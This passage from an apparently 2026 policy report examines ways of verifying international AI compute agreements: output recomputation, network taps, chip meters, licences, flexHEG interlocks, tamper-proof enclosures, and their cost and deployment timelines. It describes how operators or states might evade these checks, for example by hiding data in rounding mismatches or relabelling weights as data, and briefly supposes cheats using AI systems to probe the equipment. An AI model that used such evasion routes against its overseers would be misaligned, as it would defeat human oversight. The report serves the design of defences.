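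Part of the saving comes from proving a version of the model that uses whole numbers, which occasionally ranks a different word first than the real model does. The experimenter found that this mismatch could leave room for about 0.3 bits of hidden data per token, perhaps a tenth of what the text itself carries and far above Clymer's limit of 0.01%. Proofs that reproduce the chip's exact rounding would remove this mismatch, but they are slower.

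### What a match does not prove

Recomputation shows that the declared program produced the recorded output, but the verifier still has to decide whether that program is training or inference. This is easy if the agreement allows only a fixed list of models and software. It is much harder if operators may run their own code, because they can disguise what it does. A theorem in computer science also rules out any method for classifying every possible program correctly.

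Reuter and colleagues suggest distinguishing workloads by size instead, an approach they call compartmentalisation. A legitimate answer depends on the approved model, a small input and a modest amount of computing. A million tokens of text come to about two megabytes, while training on a trillion tokens needs a million times as much. An operator could try to hide training by splitting it into small steps, but each step would have to carry forward the model's state, which is millions of times larger than the permitted input. The approach is promising for text, but video inputs are far larger, so a rule that allowed them would leave more room to hide training.

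Compartmentalisation might also help to protect secrets. The sealed cluster contains verifier-built machines that work directly on the prover's weights and customers' messages. If these machines could leak one kilobit per second, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but stealing a 40-kilobyte description of a new training method would take about five minutes. Cankaya accepts that even a few leaked bits could matter here. He would guard the cluster much more heavily than the rest of the data centre, which is feasible because it might fill only three racks. If the prover supplied the machines instead, they could not leak to the verifier, but the verifier could no longer read the program and would have to rely on external limits such as the size of each input.

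False alarms are probably the hardest problem to solve through engineering. Suppose a verifier checks 5,000 records a day and innocent faults spoil 0.1% of them, causing about five false alarms. A prover who falsified another 0.1% would raise the total to about ten alarms a day. After a few weeks the verifier could be confident that something had changed, but the prover could blame a software update, and no single alarm would settle the matter. A verifier that had learned to ignore alarms could then miss real cheating. The same critic who questioned exact repetition made this argument about the AI inspectors that would judge whether a use was forbidden.

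Exact recomputation would make innocent mismatches very rare, but it would not help judge a workload's purpose. Cankaya says the parties must agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice, but his draft does not specify the details.

### Pilots and workshops

About 40 people attended a workshop in Berkeley initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. They mostly agreed that the first version to build should combine devices outside the chips with a separate cluster that could release very little data. At the larger AViD workshop that followed in May 2026, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that handles small numerical differences in recomputation, and another speaker described work that could make real-time proofs for leading models plausible in the coming years. *AViD Workshop 2026* nevertheless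 concludes that many of the approaches are not yet ready to deploy at scale.

Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* adds some detail on the two pilots mentioned earlier. Amodo's pilot combines its network taps with DiFR, a method for judging whether recomputed output is close enough to the original. In Lucid Computing's pilot, the government-funded team that attacks the equipment also controls the test plan, and it will publish failures as well as successes. This is a good arrangement because a company has little reason to publicise a successful attack on its own product. Amodo gives no results for either pilot, so the best published measurements are still of separate components, such as memory wipes.

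### What it would cost

Taps at the edge of a data centre are cheap. Cankaya estimates that 200,000 GPUs serving chatbots would exchange about 600 gigabits per second with the outside world. Even if the real figure were 100 times higher, the hardware to capture and hash the traffic would cost about $885,000, or roughly 0.01% of the approximately $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1, a comparable data centre. Stock exchanges already use similar devices to keep records for regulators, and the German exchange has installed 60 of them.

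Taps inside the data centre cost more because the traffic is much heavier. Cankaya estimates their cost at 0.3–0.5% of the total cost for links to storage and 0.2–1.5% for optical links between groups of chips. The copper links inside a rack such as the NVL72 are even harder to tap, and doing so would require the manufacturer's help and at least a year of preparation before production began.

In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that the initial hardware for Plan A would cost single-digit billions of dollars, with another 0.1–1% added to the cost of each new data centre. This fits Cankaya's figures if most of the taps are at the edge, but putting taps on every internal network could cost more. Besides buying hardware, operators would have to store the original data, pay guards, and give up some chip time to recomputation and wipes.

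### The case for one to two years

The claim that this equipment could be ready in one to two years rests on informed guesses, not on a completed pilot. The main basis is Clymer's judgement of what governments could secure with a year's notice:

| Measure | Ready with one year's notice? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Removing fast cables between racks | Yes | Training methods that need less communication |
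| Bandwidth limits | Yes | The same, and the needs of video |
| Recomputing outputs | Probably | Hidden data may still exceed 1% of traffic |
| Accounting for computing or memory | Probably | Nobody has demonstrated a robust version |
| Wiping memory | Perhaps not | Disks and memory that resists erasure |

Clymer first called it an open question whether any of the three stronger measures could be ready at short notice. After talking to more people, he decided it was feasible and expected some prototypes within months. He also notes that governments that started development a year before an agreement would have had two years by the end of the agreement's first year.

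Other estimates give partial support. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration of their gateway in a few months, mostly from parts already on sale. In Cankaya's larger draft, deployment in weeks or months is a design requirement, not a forecast. The earlier estimates are longer. Harack and colleagues' is a few years of serious effort, and Lucid Computing's is 18 months for two servers.

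One to two years is a reasonable estimate for cable removal, bandwidth limits and edge taps, along with recomputation of approved text models. To meet it, governments would have to pay for production while tests were still running and accept that some equipment might need replacing. That estimate looks optimistic for a complete system that could withstand a determined state, because nobody has yet shown that the leaks are small enough, and there is no agreement on how to respond to an alarm.

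## Verification built into new chips

Network taps and sealed clusters sit outside the chips, so they need guards and sensors to stop an operator from bypassing them. A mechanism inside the chip could measure the computation where it happens, and would still be there if someone moved or resold the chip. It could also shut the chip down, which no tap can do, but it takes much longer to deploy.

### Meters, licences and link limits

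The simplest design is a meter, which O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues describe in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. The chip counts clock cycles or arithmetic operations in a protected area and reports the total in a signed attestation. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for FLOP, memory traffic and power, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari considers these counters suitable for domestic regulation of cooperative companies but weak against a determined opponent.

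An *offline licence* is a file, signed by a regulator, that allows one chip to do a fixed amount of work, as measured by the meter. Once the chip has used its allowance, it stops or slows down (to 1% of normal performance in one proposal) until the operator loads a new licence. Each licence specifies its chip and has a serial number, so it can't be used on another chip or used twice. The operator can deliver it on a disk, so the chip never has to be online. Intel already sells processors with functions that customers unlock by buying a licence.

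An attacker would look for the circuit that checks the licence and try to disable it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) therefore proposes thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each one checks for permission and stops an essential operation if there is none. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would use 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari thinks blocks this small may not have room for defences against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

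Limits on links between chips would stop people from combining them into a large training cluster. In a *fixed set*, the manufacturer assigns each chip to a group and allows fast communication only within it. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, so a fixed set needs a secure way to admit replacements. An *adjustable cap* would let a regulator change the permitted number of connected chips later. Building link limits into a chip is harder to justify than building in the other mechanisms, because inspectors can get much of the same effect from slow cables.

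### A processor that watches the chip

All these mechanisms enforce a particular kind of rule, whereas *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, would let the parties change the rules later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two main parts. A small separate computer, the *guarantee processor*, checks the AI chip's work against the current rules. A *secure enclosure* around the processor and the chip protects them from tampering. The processor can sign a statement that the work followed the rules without revealing anything else about the work.

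In the design they favour, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through a component called an *interlock*, which the guarantee processor controls. The interlock encrypts outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it. The guarantee processor can therefore identify which chips are working together without relying on the AI chip's own report. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fastest links would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's own. The guarantee processor would check the AI chip's calculations by repeating a random portion of them. Ideally it would be about as powerful as one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

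To change the rules, a set number of parties, for example seven out of ten governments, would have to sign an update. An operator could refuse to install it, so the chips would also need licences that expire and work only with recent rules. If licences lasted three months, an operator could ignore a new rule for up to three months.

### One verified count of training FLOP

Suppose a developer promises to keep a training run below 10²⁶ FLOP. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the count would work like this:

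1. The operator switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory. Each interlock then creates a new identity for its chip and sets the chip's count to zero.
2. As the chip works, the interlock adds to the count.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches a log. This lists every chip whose work could have affected the data, with a separate count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher count.
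5. When the developer exports the finished model, the interlock signs a certificate containing the log. The verifier checks the signature and adds up the counts.

Keeping a separate count for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate counts, A's log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes.

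A developer could still try to hide earlier training by running a model up to the limit, exporting the weights, and importing them as "data" for a new run whose compute count starts at zero. To prevent this, the interlock would hash large amounts of incoming data, and an auditor would have to confirm where the data came from. Alternatively, the developer would have to wait before using the data. With a three-month delay between runs, joining ten runs of 10²⁶ FLOP into one of 10²⁷ would take more than two years.

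The method has two weak points. It assumes that the interlock can accurately measure its own chip's FLOP, perhaps from the chip's counters or power use. It also misses work whose results never leave the chip. During post-training, a chip might run attempts for a day, have them all fail, and send nothing on, so the log would omit that work. This gap may be small in practice, because a chip that passes on even one successful attempt also passes on its whole FLOP count.

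### Why this takes years

Engineers settle a chip's main features long before it goes on sale. Nvidia doesn't publish its schedule, but Petrie and Aarne cite reports that a major change takes three years from design to release. A 2026 estimate, based on conversations with semiconductor companies, is that any change to the chip itself takes more than two years, even if engineers already know what to build. Nvidia has just begun shipping its Rubin chips, and the next generation, Feynman, is due in 2028. A change begun in December 2026 would therefore probably miss the first Feynman chips. Adding a small control processor to the circuit board might take only a few months, but an attacker could disconnect it more easily.

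Protecting the mechanism may take longer than designing it. Most chip security stops outsiders from stealing the owner's data, but here the owner is the likely attacker. If the owner wants to hide any cheating and inspectors can visit, a tamper-evident enclosure may be enough. If the owner is willing to break the agreement openly, the enclosure has to disable the chip before the attack succeeds. One design puts a mesh of fine wires in the enclosure's walls. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical resistance, which triggers a surge of stored electricity that burns out the chip.

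An enclosure that destroys its chip when it detects a probe is difficult to build around an AI chip, which can give off 1,200 watts of heat. The enclosure has to let the heat out without letting a probe in. It must also almost never destroy a chip by mistake. If each enclosure did so once every thousand years on average, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them a year.

IBM and Private Machines already sell small security devices with the highest rating under the US standard for physical protection. Nobody has publicly broken the current models, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today. They find it hard to estimate what each attack would cost.

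The difficulty of tampering with each chip matters because a cheat may need thousands of them. Ansari argues that a state laboratory could cut into a chip and edit its circuits, but could not plausibly do this to thousands. This is a good argument for licences, since the cheat would have to break every chip it wanted to use. It is a weaker argument for link limits because, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, a few compromised chips could carry data between clusters that are supposed to be separate.

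### Comparing the estimates

Published estimates range from two years to twelve, largely because they cover different things. According to Ansari, the oldest, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), allows 18 months to 4 years for leading chip firms to develop the mechanisms, and another 4 years for the mechanisms to become widespread enough.

Scher and Thiergart estimate how long each mechanism would take to design and implement: 1–3 years for licences on current chips through firmware, 1–5 for tamper-evident or tamper-proof chips, 2–5 for flexHEGs and 3–5 for link limits built into chips. They assume political will comparable to that behind the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, call their assumptions very optimistic, and have low confidence in most of the figures.

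Petrie and Aarne expect adding flexHEGs to all leading chip designs to take 1–4 years. After that, they allow another 2.7–3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development. If engineers could easily add flexHEGs to existing chips, or provide the same functions through firmware, deployment might take only 2–4 years in total.

The longest estimate is a forecast from around the beginning of 2026. It starts from a CNAS figure of 4–8 years to develop fully tamper-proof chips and subtracts a year for progress since that figure was published. It then adds 3–5 years to replace the chips in major data centres and one year for governments to write the rules, which puts wide deployment between 2033 and 2038.

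| Estimate | Time to develop | Time to spread | Finished if work began in December 2026 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | Mid-2032 to end of 2034 | Leading chip firms do the work |
| Scher and Thiergart, flexHEGs | 2–5 years in total | Included | End of 2028 to end of 2031 | Governments treat it as an emergency |
| Petrie and Aarne, built into chips | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | Mid-2030 to late 2034 | Manufacturers help and compute keeps growing |
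| Petrie and Aarne, added to existing chips | 2–4 years in total | Included | End of 2028 to end of 2030 | Integration is easy |
| 2026 estimate for changes to the chip | Over 2 years | Not covered | First chips in 2029 or later | Engineers already know what to build |
| Forecast for tamper-proof chips | 3–7 years | 3–5 years | End of 2032 to end of 2038 | Major data centres replace their chips |

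The early dates are for equipment added to existing chips, or depend on an emergency effort. Estimates that include both a new chip and the time for it to spread mostly end in the 2030s. The agreement among the later dates is weaker evidence because the longest forecast takes its development time from CNAS. None of the estimates allows for AI speeding up the engineering. AI could shorten the design stage considerably, but would probably speed up manufacturing and replacement less.

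On the middle forecast given earlier, there is a 57% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will exist by the end of 2029. Verification would be working by then only on the most optimistic estimates in the table.

### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

Suppose every new AI chip has the mechanism from a certain date, and the world's total compute grows *g*-fold a year. After *t* years the total is *g*ᵗ times as large, while the older chips supply at most what they did at the start. Their share is therefore at most 1/*g*ᵗ, and less if some have worn out.

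Petrie and Aarne based their replacement time on older data in which Nvidia's installed compute doubled every ten months, or grew about 2.3-fold a year. Growth is now slightly faster, at 2.6-fold over the past year according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The table compares these two rates with two slower ones.

| Yearly growth in compute | Older chips' largest share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
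|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold (current) | 38% | 15% | 6% | 0.8% |
| 2.3-fold | 43% | 19% | 8% | 1.6% |
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 30% | 13% |
| 1.2-fold | 83% | 69% | 58% | 40% |

The slower rates matter because an agreement might restrict chip production. Unmonitored chips would then make up a large share of the total for much longer. Growth could also slow without an agreement. Quarterly additions grew about sixfold a year in 2023 but have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, though it is not statistically significant.

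Even when chips without the mechanism are a small share of the total, they can provide a lot of computing power. The world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and that figure reaches about 200 million by the start of 2029 in the AI Futures Project's scenario. If every new chip had the mechanism from then on, the older ones would make up at most 6% of the total three years later, but they could supply up to 200 million H100-equivalents, enough for 2,000 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP lasting 16 weeks each.

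Buyers who expected a mandate could stockpile unmonitored chips before it took effect. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) therefore propose that an international body register chips without the mechanism and check that nobody moves them to secret sites. Those chips would still need inspections or external equipment as long as they could be used for something dangerous.

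### Where the work stands in 2026

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build this decade. That date now looks unachievable. They proposed a budget of $10 million to $100 million and four projects: the enclosure, the guarantee processor, an accurate record of each computation, and software to check the record against the rules. Their staffing estimates add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work needed to combine the parts.

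Actual funding has been much smaller. FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Developers demonstrated an early prototype the same month, but it relied on detailed measurements of power use and did not include the interlock. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned Petrie and Aarne's reports. By early 2026, no flexHEG projects were active. The work is expensive and may bring in little revenue, so chip companies have had little reason to pursue it.

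Some of the components may sell commercially. The startup Tamper Sec is developing physical protection for existing servers, and another startup, Earendil, is working on hardware that destroys itself when someone tampers with it. AI companies might buy such products to prevent the theft of model weights, which would pay for some of the hardening that a treaty needs. The companies would have much less reason to pay for a guarantee processor that reports on their own work.

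In April 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms and rated how close each was to use. He rated physical inspection, cloud companies' records and basic power monitoring as ready. FLOP meters, flexHEGs, off-switches and hardware-enforced licences still needed research and development, and built-in limits on the chips' links were speculative. He concluded that the mechanisms most useful for verifying a treaty are the least mature.

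Ansari also warns that governments may have limited time to require these mechanisms, because doing so depends on there being few chip makers, and China is trying to build its own chip industry. He relied on published work and took the more cautious view when sources disagreed, so he may have underestimated secret progress by companies or governments. Still, there is no sign in the funding record that a finished system is about to appear.

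### Objections and replies

Critics worry that these mechanisms would create new security holes. Someone who stole a regulator's signing key could issue false licences, and a flaw in the guarantee processor could expose a company's models or let an attacker shut down its chips. Designers can reduce these risks by keeping the processor simple, publishing its design, and requiring several parties to sign each licence or update. Operators could receive licences through a *data diode*, a device that lets data in but not out. FlexHEGs' encrypted links would also make it harder to steal a model as it moves between chips. These are good replies for a mechanism that only reports, but they are less reassuring for an off-switch, because one undiscovered flaw could disable chips that hospitals or power companies depend on.

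Governments might also abuse the power to switch off chips. Most leading chip companies are American, so other countries could reasonably fear that the US government would withhold licences to pressure them in an unrelated dispute. Ansari points out that nuclear inspectors, often the model for AI verification, cannot remotely shut down a country's reactors.

Requiring many governments to approve each change would make it harder for one of them to abuse the mechanism, but easier for a few to block a necessary update. Petrie and Aarne suggest a minimum level of performance that nobody could revoke. Too high a minimum would weaken the mechanism, and too low a minimum would give users little protection. Fixing a security flaw in this permanent fallback would also require the users' cooperation. A system that only reports violations avoids most of these problems, which is probably worth the loss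 of automatic enforcement in an agreement between rivals.

Chip makers object that customers may switch to rivals whose chips lack these mechanisms. Supporters reply that the mechanisms could increase sales. CNAS argues that broad export controls already harm American companies and may push other countries to build supply chains without those companies. If governments could verify where a chip was and what it was doing, they might allow its sale to more countries. O'Gara and colleagues accept that governments would need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing export controls, and think the mechanisms are more likely to prevent new ones.

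For now, buyers have few alternatives at the largest scale. Epoch AI estimates that a major Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. This gap may not last, and controls that buyers dislike would give them a reason to invest in Chinese chips. The objection is therefore strongest against a rule that only the United States adopts, and would be much weaker if an agreement also covered Chinese manufacturers.

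The last objection is that a country that designs or makes the chips could plant a secret way around the checks, which inspectors might never find. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two encryption standards in this way. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival states design the sensitive parts together and justify every choice. If they can't cooperate that closely, each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless the two processors agreed. Each side could also build its own enclosure, with one inside the other. This duplication might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

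Requiring two processors to agree makes secret cheating harder, but it also lets either side stop the other's chips by causing a disagreement. A third processor and a majority vote would help if the rivals could find a third supplier they both trusted. Inspectors would also have to compare finished chips with the agreed design, because someone could add a flaw during manufacture. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to detect such changes, finds that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommends using several together. Each added safeguard would need its own development and testing, which is another reason to doubt the shortest estimates of how long it would take to develop chips that rival states could trust.

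## Set the start date for each measure

The quickest checks take about three months to put in place, equipment for existing data centres takes about eighteen months, and mechanisms built into new chips take around seven years. There are forecasts of when the hazards will arrive, but no fixed dates. A planner can combine these lead times and forecasts using the newsvendor rule from operations research. The rule is named after newspaper sellers, who lose a little on every unsold paper and more on every customer they turn away.

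### The rule

Let *H* be the date when the hazard arrives, and *F*(*t*) the chance that it has arrived by date *t*. The planner chooses *T*, the date when the measure is ready. Each year that the measure is ready before the hazard arrives adds a loss of *a*, from money tied up, wear and the risk of leaked secrets. Each year that the hazard exists without the measure adds a loss of *b*.

Suppose the planner has picked a date and considers finishing one day later. If the hazard has not arrived by then, which has a probability of 1 − *F*(*T*), the extra day saves one day's share of *a*. If it has arrived, which has a probability of *F*(*T*), the extra day adds one day's share of *b*. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

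*a* × (1 − *F*(*T*)) > *b* × *F*(*T*)

As *T* moves later, *F*(*T*) rises, so the saving shrinks and the loss grows. Expected cost is lowest where the two sides are equal, and rearranging gives

*F*(*T*) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If each year late is 19 times as bad as each year early, then *b* = 19*a* and the right side is 1/20, so the measure should be ready by the date at which the chance that the hazard has arrived reaches 5%. The possibility that the hazard never arrives favours waiting, and the rule already accounts for it.

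Nobody has measured *a* and *b*, but a rough calculation suggests that *b* could plausibly be 19 times *a*. Kokotajlo estimated that the initial hardware for an agreement would cost single-digit billions of dollars. If $5 billion of equipment loses a fifth of its value each year, buying it a year too early costs $1 billion. Without the equipment, governments in an emergency might have to switch data centres off. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and at $3 an hour each, switching them off for a year would lose about $390 billion of computing. If being a year late creates even a one in twenty chance of such a shutdown, the expected cost is about $20 billion. This calculation leaves out the harm from the hazard itself, which would raise *b*, and the harm from leaked secrets, which would raise *a*.

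### Start dates under three forecasts

The three forecasts given earlier are for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher. If the chance in each period is spread evenly, the cumulative chance reaches 5% in early January 2027 on the short forecast, in mid-February 2027 on the middle one and at the end of 2027 on the long one. The table subtracts each lead time from those dates.

| Measure | Lead time | Start by: short forecast | Start by: middle forecast | Start by: long forecast |
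|---|---|---|---|---|
| First inspectors, or a simple firmware check | 3 months | October 2026 | November 2026 | End of September 2027 |
| Network taps and recomputation in existing data centres | 18 months | July 2025 | August 2025 | End of June 2026 |
| Mechanisms built into new chips | 7 years | January 2020 | February 2020 | End of 2020 |

Eight of the nine start dates have passed. Under the long forecast, the three-month measure can still wait until next autumn, but work on the taps should have begun five months ago.

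The two start dates in late 2026 depend on spreading the risk evenly over the period, which probably puts too much of it into the next few weeks. If the chance instead grows with the square of the time elapsed, the three-month measure should start in late December 2026 under the short forecast and late February 2027 under the middle one. The longer measures are still more than a year late under both forecasts.

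The next table shows the chance that the hazard arrives first if work on each measure begins in December 2026.

| Lead time | Ready | Short forecast | Middle forecast | Long forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | March 2027 | 14% | 6% | 1% |
| 18 months | June 2028 | 68% | 33% | 9% |
| 7 years | December 2033 | 95% | 78% | 48% |

A missed start date is a reason to begin at once. Under the middle forecast, if work on the taps begins now, they still have a two in three chance of being ready in time. With *b* = 19*a*, each month of delay would be as bad, on average, as leaving finished equipment idle for almost six months. Even if the hazard arrives first, the taps still shorten the period in which nobody can check for it. The hazard has already arrived in the case of large-scale hacking by a state that runs its own model without safeguards, so *F*(*T*) is 1 and the rule is to finish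 as soon as possible.

However, the rule covers only when to finish a measure, not whether to build it. Under the short forecast, chips with built-in mechanisms would almost certainly arrive after the hazard, so their value would depend entirely on what they could still prevent in 2034.

### Where the rule needs correcting

If the lead time is uncertain, the planner needs to start earlier to keep the chance of finishing after the hazard arrives at 5%, even if the average lead time stays the same. Suppose a set of taps has a four in five chance of taking ten and a half months and a one in five chance of taking four years. The average is still eighteen months, but on the long forecast the start date moves from the end of June 2026 to early February. Hardware projects meant to withstand a hostile state probably do carry a similar risk of long delay, because testers may find a flaw that forces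 a redesign.

AI may shorten the engineering, and it would help most in futures where the hazard comes soon. The speedup matters less for the slowest measures. If a seven-year mechanism needs three years of design and four years of manufacture and replacement, AI that tripled the speed of design would still leave a total of five years. The start date on the long forecast would move from the end of 2020 to the end of 2022.

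The three forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, which would make *H* later. If a slowdown pushed the whole long forecast back by a year, the start date for the taps would move to June 2027. Larsen and Dean expected roughly that much delay from their fourfold cut in research compute. Crude checks that work soon could therefore allow time to develop better ones. But governments may refuse to slow down until they can verify that their rivals are doing the same, so a planner should not count on this delay when scheduling the verification measures it depends on.

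The rule also assumes that the tenth month without a check does as much harm as the first. For automated AI research, most of the harm might come at once, if one company or state gains a decisive lead before anyone can check. Let *K* be the harm from missing that moment. Each year of waiting still saves *a*, but it now adds an expected loss of *K* times the yearly chance that the hazard arrives. The measure should be ready before that chance reaches *a*/*K*. If *K* is 20 times *a*, the limit is 5% a year. In the long forecast, the yearly chance is just under 5% in 2027 and about 10% in 2028, so the measure should still be ready by the end of 2027. The start dates hardly change, but in this case a late measure loses nearly all its value.

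Other harms may build up slowly. For example, the damage from a newly capable open model might grow over months as more criminals learn to use it. A slightly late measure could then allow little extra harm, so the planner could start somewhat later than the rule suggests.

The last correction is for how long a check stays useful. On the short forecast, the median date for the hazard is autumn 2027, and a chip mechanism begun now would be ready about six years after that. If the compute needed for a training run falls by two-thirds each year, it would fall more than 700-fold in those six years, and many dangerous runs would fit on unmonitored hardware. On the long forecast, the median is early 2034, so the same chips would arrive at about the right time and stay useful for years. The slowest measures are therefore most valuable to people who expect the hazard late, although chips that can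 detect large fleets of running models would keep some value on any forecast.

### The time governments need

None of these start dates allows time for negotiation. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines more than 50 years of the closest precedent, nuclear arms control. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 persuaded world leaders to act. A treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space followed in 1963, and states could check it mostly with distant sensors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required inspections inside countries without nuclear weapons, did not open for signature until 1968. The gap is consistent with intrusive checks taking longer to negotiate, though two treaties are too few to establish a rule.

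Baker found that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of a weaker one. Inspectors of civilian nuclear programmes began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for long-range ones. The strongest systems have no known major failures. An earlier system that focused on declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, which persuaded governments to strengthen the rules.

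Baker concludes that governments should begin with an incomplete AI verification system and give officials the legal powers to close the gaps quickly once they have political support. This is the most useful lesson from the nuclear case, but it is somewhat discouraging, because the nuclear powers had decades to improve their checks and still needed a near disaster to fix the largest gap.

The May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi led to US-China government talks on AI safety, although only Beijing announced them as a formal outcome, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials then discussed AI during trade negotiations in September. Later that month, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News' *China and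 the US agree* (2026)). The next exchange was due by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A warning channel would be useful, but it falls far short of letting inspectors into data centres.

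Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and blames bureaucracy as well as mistrust. In both countries, the people who know how to test advanced models are not the people with authority. The main American testing centre, CAISI, relies on voluntary arrangements with AI companies, and in April the White House forced out its new head after four days. China has no evaluator with clear authority either. An earlier channel, opened in Geneva in 2024, ended when the US administration changed, mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it without technical experts who had authority over the models. A two-year process that started now would finish only shortly before the next presidential term begins in January 2029.

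Negotiation causes much less delay if engineers work on the taps at the same time. Suppose the talks need another two years and the taps need eighteen months. If engineers wait for an agreement, the taps will be ready in June 2030. If they begin now, the taps will be ready before the agreement, which will arrive in December 2028. On the middle forecast, the chance that the hazard comes before both are in place is about 60% if engineers wait and 43% if they begin now. On the long forecast, the chances are 26% and 14%.

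Talks can also shorten the engineering by settling what the equipment has to prove. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how to turn broad safety goals into specific, checkable claims. The researchers discuss verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. They acknowledge that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further testing. Joint research is worth starting early, because one country cannot simply hand finished equipment to a suspicious rival. IFP similarly recommends that the US government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

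### The order of steps in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is the most detailed published attempt to put the politics and the engineering in order. Its authors offer it as a recommendation and give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo explained the sequence in July 2026 in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

1. In 2027 the United States takes modest steps of its own, such as paying for verification hardware, tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers.
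2. In 2029 it makes a deal with China. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and find the existing ones.
3. They stop all new training for about six months. Technicians convert existing data centres so that they can run models for customers but cannot do large training runs.
4. Both countries build new data centres for training, which publish their research activity. Each country puts them where its rival could destroy them if the deal collapsed.
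5. Training resumes at a cautious pace. It stops again in the 2030s, when AI matches top human experts, until researchers can show that going further is safe.

The summary by hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, puts the long negotiations over joint rules after the start of the training pause. This order is sensible because a pause is much simpler to define than a full set of rules for AI research. Governments would still have to agree on the pause, but most of the political lead time would no longer delay the first check.

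Kokotajlo says the plan does not depend on new technology. Inspectors could go to every data centre today and confirm by touch that the chips were cold and switched off. He thinks a crash programme could then build monitored data centres in six to eighteen months. If conversion kits were ready in advance, existing data centres could keep serving customers during that time. If governments planned even earlier, they could write the requirements into the rules for new data centres and avoid nearly all disruption. Preparing late therefore need not make an agreement impossible, but it makes one much more expensive and governments less likely to accept it.

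The plan's most obvious timing problem is that it starts in 2029. When Kokotajlo gave the interview, his median estimate for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, and by November he and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. He now wishes the scenario had begun with serious regulation inside the United States, followed by an invitation to China to match it. Domestic rules would provide some protection during the talks and show China that the United States was willing to make real sacrifices. They might also let China catch up slightly, but that seems acceptable if it means not having to wait for a foreign government.

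A critic of the AI Futures Project plan objected that it has no procedure for settling disputes other than threats and the destruction of data centres. If a Chinese company made a discovery that worried American regulators, the two presidents would have to argue it out. The critic thought that neither country would sign on those terms, and doubted that China would want the deal at all, since its models are only about eight months behind and it leads in many other industries. A co-author replied that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the present situation, and that a country that is falling behind has more reason to want one. Dispute procedures would still take a long time to negotiate, so diplomats should start before 2029 even if the first agreement leaves them out.

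In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Davidson objects that the plan holds back software while letting the world accumulate chips. Compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down, an explosion that would once have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Verification that needed several days to expose cheating would be good enough in 2029 but useless later, so the equipment would have to get much faster as the agreement aged. Cheats might also have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for flaws in the equipment.

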